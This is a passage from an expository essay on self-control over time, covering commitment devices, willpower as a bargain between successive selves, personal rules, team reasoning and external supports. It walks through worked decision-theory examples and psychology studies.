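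A commitment device can also help an agent whose only problem is pessimism. *Language-based Games* (2013) describes such devices as actions people take because they make some later action seem more likely, such as leaving a book on top of their keys so they won't forget it. In the report example, the evening self estimated a 0.3 chance that the morning self would write. If promising a colleague a draft by noon raises this estimate to 0.6, preparing is worth 2 and the report gets done. The promise only had to change the evening self's belief, because the morning self would have written either way.

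These devices can be costly and inflexible. A ticket for the last film is useless to someone who falls ill that day. An alarm clock on the far side of the room works by making it unpleasant to stay in bed. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes this as coercion, which may leave the later self resentful. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that paying to penalise or remove options may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the benefits of self-control. It would be more direct for the later self to keep to the plan while remaining free to abandon it.

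### Willpower as a bargain

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower as a bargain between an agent's successive selves. Each self resists temptation because it sees its own choice as evidence of what later selves will do.

Suppose that every evening an agent can watch television, which is worth 4 at once, or work, which is worth 6 the next day. If β is 1/2, working is worth only 3 to it tonight, so the agent watches television. Now suppose it thinks tonight's choice will affect the next ten evenings. Seen from tonight, television on a later evening is worth 2 and work is worth 3. Working tonight therefore loses 1 but gains 1 for every later evening on which it leads the agent to work. If working tonight raises the chance of working on each of the ten evenings by more than 10 percentage points, the agent should work.

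Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, quote Ainslie's reason why a person's successive choices are linked. People don't know what they will choose in future, and their best information is what they have chosen before. Someone who has given in often enough to doubt himself, but not often enough to lose hope, will change his forecast a good deal after one more choice. A single lapse can do so much damage because it lowers his expectations of himself, which leaves him less to protect the next day and makes him more likely to give in again.

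An experiment by Kirby and Guastello supports part of this account. For each participant, they first found two sums such that the participant preferred the smaller one today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days. They then offered the same choice again and told participants, truthfully, that it would come up four more times at ten-day intervals and that they could choose differently each time. A third of them now chose the larger sum. When the researchers suggested that the first choice was the best indication of the later ones, 46 per cent did, though the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. When participants had to make a single choice for the whole series, 84 per cent chose the larger sums. Many people therefore seem to want the larger sums but not to trust themselves to keep choosing them.

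Someone who makes this bargain may also be confusing causing something with revealing it. Quattrone and Tversky told one group of people that being able to keep a hand in very cold water was a sign of a good heart, and told another group that it was a sign of a bad one. The first group kept their hands in for longer and the second for less time, although this could not change their hearts. Working tonight would likewise do nothing to get more work done later if it only revealed a fixed amount of willpower. The bargain makes sense only if later selves remember the choice and act differently because of it.

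### Why a lapse counts as a precedent

If an agent knew exactly how strong its willpower was, it would learn nothing from a lapse. Its selves could still agree to treat a lapse as the end of the bargain, but the next self would have good reason to forgive the lapse and start again. Bénabou and Tirole therefore assume that the agent is unsure of its willpower, whereas in their 2002 model it was unsure of its ability to succeed.

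Suppose an agent has one job to do on Saturday and another on Sunday. Each morning it can start the job or stay on the sofa. A day on the sofa is worth 3, but in the morning it feels like 6. If the agent starts, then in the afternoon it can stop with half the job done, worth 5, or put in 4 units of effort and finish the whole job, worth 12. The effort feels like 4 to a strong-willed agent and 8 to a weak-willed one. Finishing adds 7 in value, so on Sunday, when there is no later job, a strong-willed agent finishes and a weak-willed one stops.

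The agent doesn't know whether it is strong-willed or weak-willed until it feels the urge to stop on Saturday afternoon. By Sunday it remembers whether it finished, but not how strong the urge was. Starting on Sunday is worth 8 if it is strong-willed and 5 if it is weak-willed, so it starts only if it believes its chance of being strong-willed is above 1/3.

Now take a weak-willed agent that began Saturday above this threshold. If it stops work that afternoon, Sunday's self will remember the lapse, conclude that it is weak-willed, and stay on the sofa, getting 3 instead of the 5 from starting the second job. Finishing on Saturday is therefore worth 7 plus the 2 it would otherwise lose on Sunday. That makes 9, which is more than the 8 from stopping, so the agent finishes. A strong-willed agent finishes too, so Sunday's self learns nothing from Saturday and starts the second job. The weak-willed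 agent gets 8 on Saturday and 5 on Sunday, 13 altogether.

The agent would do worse if it knew itself better. If Sunday's self could recall the urge, it would stay on the sofa whatever had happened on Saturday. Saturday's self would then have no reputation to protect and would stop halfway, for a total of 5 + 3 = 8. This agent gains 5 because its later self is unsure, whereas the evening self in the report example lost 6 because it was wrong about itself.

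For the rule to work, the agent has to forget the urge but remember the lapse. In this example, the rule fails if a lapse has less than a 50 per cent chance of coming to mind on Sunday. Keeping a journal or putting money for different purposes in separate envelopes can therefore help, even though neither prevents the agent from doing anything. An agent that has given in seems to have little reason to write it down, but Bénabou and Tirole answer that it doesn't have to. If it records its successes, and inventing a convincing one is too much trouble, a blank page will count as a lapse.

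The rule also requires some initial confidence. Suppose the agent thinks it has only a 20 per cent chance of being strong-willed. If weak-willed agents always finished on Saturday, finishing would not raise the agent's confidence, and Sunday's self would not start. In equilibrium, weak-willed agents finish half the time. Finishing then raises the agent's confidence to 1/3, and Sunday's self starts half the time.

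If someone else forces this agent to finish on Saturday, its confidence stays at 20 per cent and it never starts on Sunday. If left to itself, it has a 30 per cent chance of starting. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that strict parents can get children to behave well now but prevent them from finding out what they could do alone. Strict parenting may still be worthwhile for children with very little confidence.

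### Rules that become too strict

An agent that judges itself by its actions may become afraid to make sensible exceptions. Suppose that one day in ten it is ill, and finishing a job takes 8 units of effort instead of 4. Finishing adds only 7, so even a strong-willed agent should stop. But if Sunday's self would take any unfinished job as proof of weakness, it would stay on the sofa, which is worth 3, even though a strong-willed agent could expect 7.7 from starting. The agent therefore works through its illness to avoid losing the difference of 4.7.

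The Sunday self's harsh judgement is self-confirming. Failing to finish when ill is a sign of weakness if strong-willed agents always finish, but not if they also stop when they are ill. A confident agent can follow either rule, but one with little confidence needs the strict one, because its Sunday self won't start without evidence of strength from Saturday.

The lenient rule also works only if Sunday's self can tell whether the illness was real. When it can't, weak-willed agents use illness as an excuse, while strong-willed ones become stricter with themselves because they distrust even true excuses. In the worst case, the weak-willed give in regardless and the strong-willed work when they shouldn't, so the rule only does harm. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that miserliness, workaholism and anorexia can work this way, though the model doesn't show that they usually do.

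Some people seem to worry that their own rules are too strict. Kivetz and Simonson asked people to choose which prize they would receive if they won a draw. About 25 per cent chose a luxury such as a massage over cash of equal or greater value, and explained that they would otherwise spend the money on things like rent. When the prize was credit towards groceries, only 8 per cent preferred it to cash.

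Strict rules are also fragile. Psychologists have found that "Just Say No" campaigns often backfire, because people who break the rule once conclude that they have no self-control and give up. One remedy is to keep rules narrow. Someone who admits she can't resist dessert can break her diet without losing faith in her ability to work. But a narrow rule is also easier to break, because less is at risk. A resolution to "always finish what I start" is strong because it covers so much, but one unfinished book can weaken all of it.

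Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether personal rules work because people care about their reputation with themselves. Kirby and Guastello's participants treated their choices as linked, but the experiment doesn't show that they were worried about their willpower.

### A day self and a night self

In 2025 the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx proposed a model in which a night self keeps the commitments of a day self in order to build a reputation. The two selves play the same game repeatedly. Suppose the day self can leave the office early and count on the night self to finish the work at home. If the night self does the work, each gets a payoff of 2. If it watches television instead, it gets 3 and the day self loses 1. If the day self stays at the office, both get 0. If the day self would stop trusting the night self after one broken commitment, the night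 self would get 1 more tonight by breaking its word than by keeping it, but 2 less on every later night. It therefore keeps its word unless it cares very little about the future.

According to *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, the model assumes that the same day self and the same night self play every round, although each round is supposed to be a different day. If tonight's self is a separate decision-maker that cares only about tonight, the day self's future trust is worth nothing to it, and it watches television. But a weaker assumption may be enough for it to keep its word. If tonight's self gives later night selves' gains half the weight of its own, breaking its word gains it 1 tonight and loses it 1 for each later night. It should then keep its word if there are at least two more nights to come.

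### Asking what I should do over time

In the accounts so far, each self predicts the others and then chooses what is best for itself. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton instead treats strength of will as sticking to one's resolutions. Someone who has resolved to eat only one biscuit refuses a second without reconsidering.

Temptation changes how people judge their options. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that resolutions, as Holton describes them, don't block this effect. Gold points out that as soon as a woman notices she has a resolution about biscuits, she can infer that her judgement has probably shifted in favour of a second one. Holton agrees that if she does reconsider, it would be rational for her to change her mind.

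In standard decision theory, each self asks "What should I do now?" Gold proposes that the woman instead ask "What should I-over-time do?" and then do her present self's part in the answer. Economists call this team reasoning when members of a group do it. The best plan for the woman over time is to eat one biscuit, so she stops after the first, even if a second would be better for her present self.

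Reasoning as a team with one's later selves is different from caring about them. Both selves of the agent with the keys cared about the same outcome, but each took the other's habit as given, so the agent kept using the coat pocket. An agent that reasons as a team compares whole plans, so it chooses the hook.

A self that uses team reasoning still has to consider whether its other selves will reason in the same way. An evening self that prepares because preparing and writing is the best plan will lose 4 if the morning self considers only what it wants now. Professor Procrastinate would make the same mistake if he accepted the review because accepting and writing it is the best plan. Team reasoning fixes a coordination failure when the selves can count on each other to use it, but each self still has to forecast whether the others will.

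Gold also concedes that resisting and giving in can both be rational ways of pursuing a goal, depending on whether the agent identifies with its present self or with the whole person. When tempted, the present self may be worse off if it stops at one biscuit. Showing that the agent ought to stop requires a further reason to identify with the whole person, and Gold only sketches where that reason might come from.

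### Identity as a line that selves respect

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* suggests that a recovering alcoholic refuses a drink because staying sober has become part of who she is. She probably doesn't calculate how one lapse would affect her later forecasts. The paper compares an identity to a Schelling fence, a line so obvious that people can expect each other to respect it without discussing it. An evening self that thinks of itself as someone who finishes reports would prepare without estimating *p*, as long as it expected the morning self to have the same identity. This could save a bounded agent a lot of work, since it would not have to consider what each self believes about the others' beliefs.

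The post conjectures that, for some kinds of agent whose selves each choose well given their beliefs, there is a shared identity that all the selves can be seen as respecting. This identity would let each self stop calculating what the others will do. A fixed routine, such as swimming every Monday and running every Tuesday, would be a trivial example.

The post's formal model would need three additions to prove anything more interesting. The first is beliefs about later selves' beliefs. Game theorists already have a theory of such hierarchies, but it would have to be adapted to selves that only look forward in time. The second is a better account of which threats a self would carry out. The third is a way to measure how similar two choices are, which would allow identities looser than an exact routine.

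A proof that such an identity exists might show very little. The post says that the woman who runs every day because she expects to give up if she swims has an identity of a kind, based on distrust of herself. If any stable pattern counts as an identity, having one doesn't make an agent's conduct any better. It would be more useful to prove when a bounded agent can find an identity that leads to a good plan.

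Charlie's identity as a hard worker makes her predictable, but it also keeps her tired, because she felt too guilty to go to bed after an unproductive day. She might do better to think of herself as someone who gets a lot done in a week, which would let her go to bed. But if she redefines herself whenever a rule becomes inconvenient, the new identity won't restrain her.

### Supports outside the head

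Most people can multiply 43 by 87 on paper but not in their heads. Heath and Anderson, in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, argue that willpower is similar. Much of what looks like self-discipline comes from organising life so that it rarely calls for any. They describe three ways to arrange one's surroundings:

- Triggers start a routine. Someone who means to run before breakfast can put her running shoes in front of the coffee maker.
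- Chutes make a good action easier. The Schröder House, built in 1924, has a fold-down desk by the front door with pens and stamps, so that its owner could answer letters as soon as she opened them.
- Ladders make a bad action harder. Deleting a bookmark adds a few seconds to the trip to a distracting website, which may be enough.

Other people provide support too. Deadlines often work even when everyone knows that missing them has no bad consequences, and couples may give each other permission to nag. These supports can help an agent whatever it believes about itself. An employer can set a deadline for a naive agent that won't ask for one, and shoes left in the way can remind a forgetful agent to go for its run.

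Heath and Anderson point out that first- and second-year university students have more trouble with procrastination than the general public, but that how much they procrastinate is a poor predictor of their work habits in other settings. If procrastination were mainly due to character, one would expect it to appear in those settings too. Heath and Anderson instead attribute it to students having just lost their parents' supervision and the familiar places where they used to work.

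Bénabou and Tirole's model suggests another explanation, that years of supervision kept some students from building confidence in their own willpower. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, because most jobs come with new supervisors and deadlines, so students might work well later in either case. If the students lack support, the university should provide it, but if they lack confidence, it should give them some tasks they are free to neglect, starting with ones where failure would not matter much.

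People also don't choose many of the supports they rely on. It was once easier to go to bed on time because television stations stopped broadcasting around midnight and the bars closed. Restoring such limits would help people who can't organise their own, but it would also restrict those who don't need them. Heath and Anderson acknowledge the danger of paternalism, but reply that while society isn't responsible for everyone who pays their taxes late, it should avoid dismantling supports people depend on, especially since those with the fewest resources find them hardest to replace. They leave open how far governments should go in building new ones.
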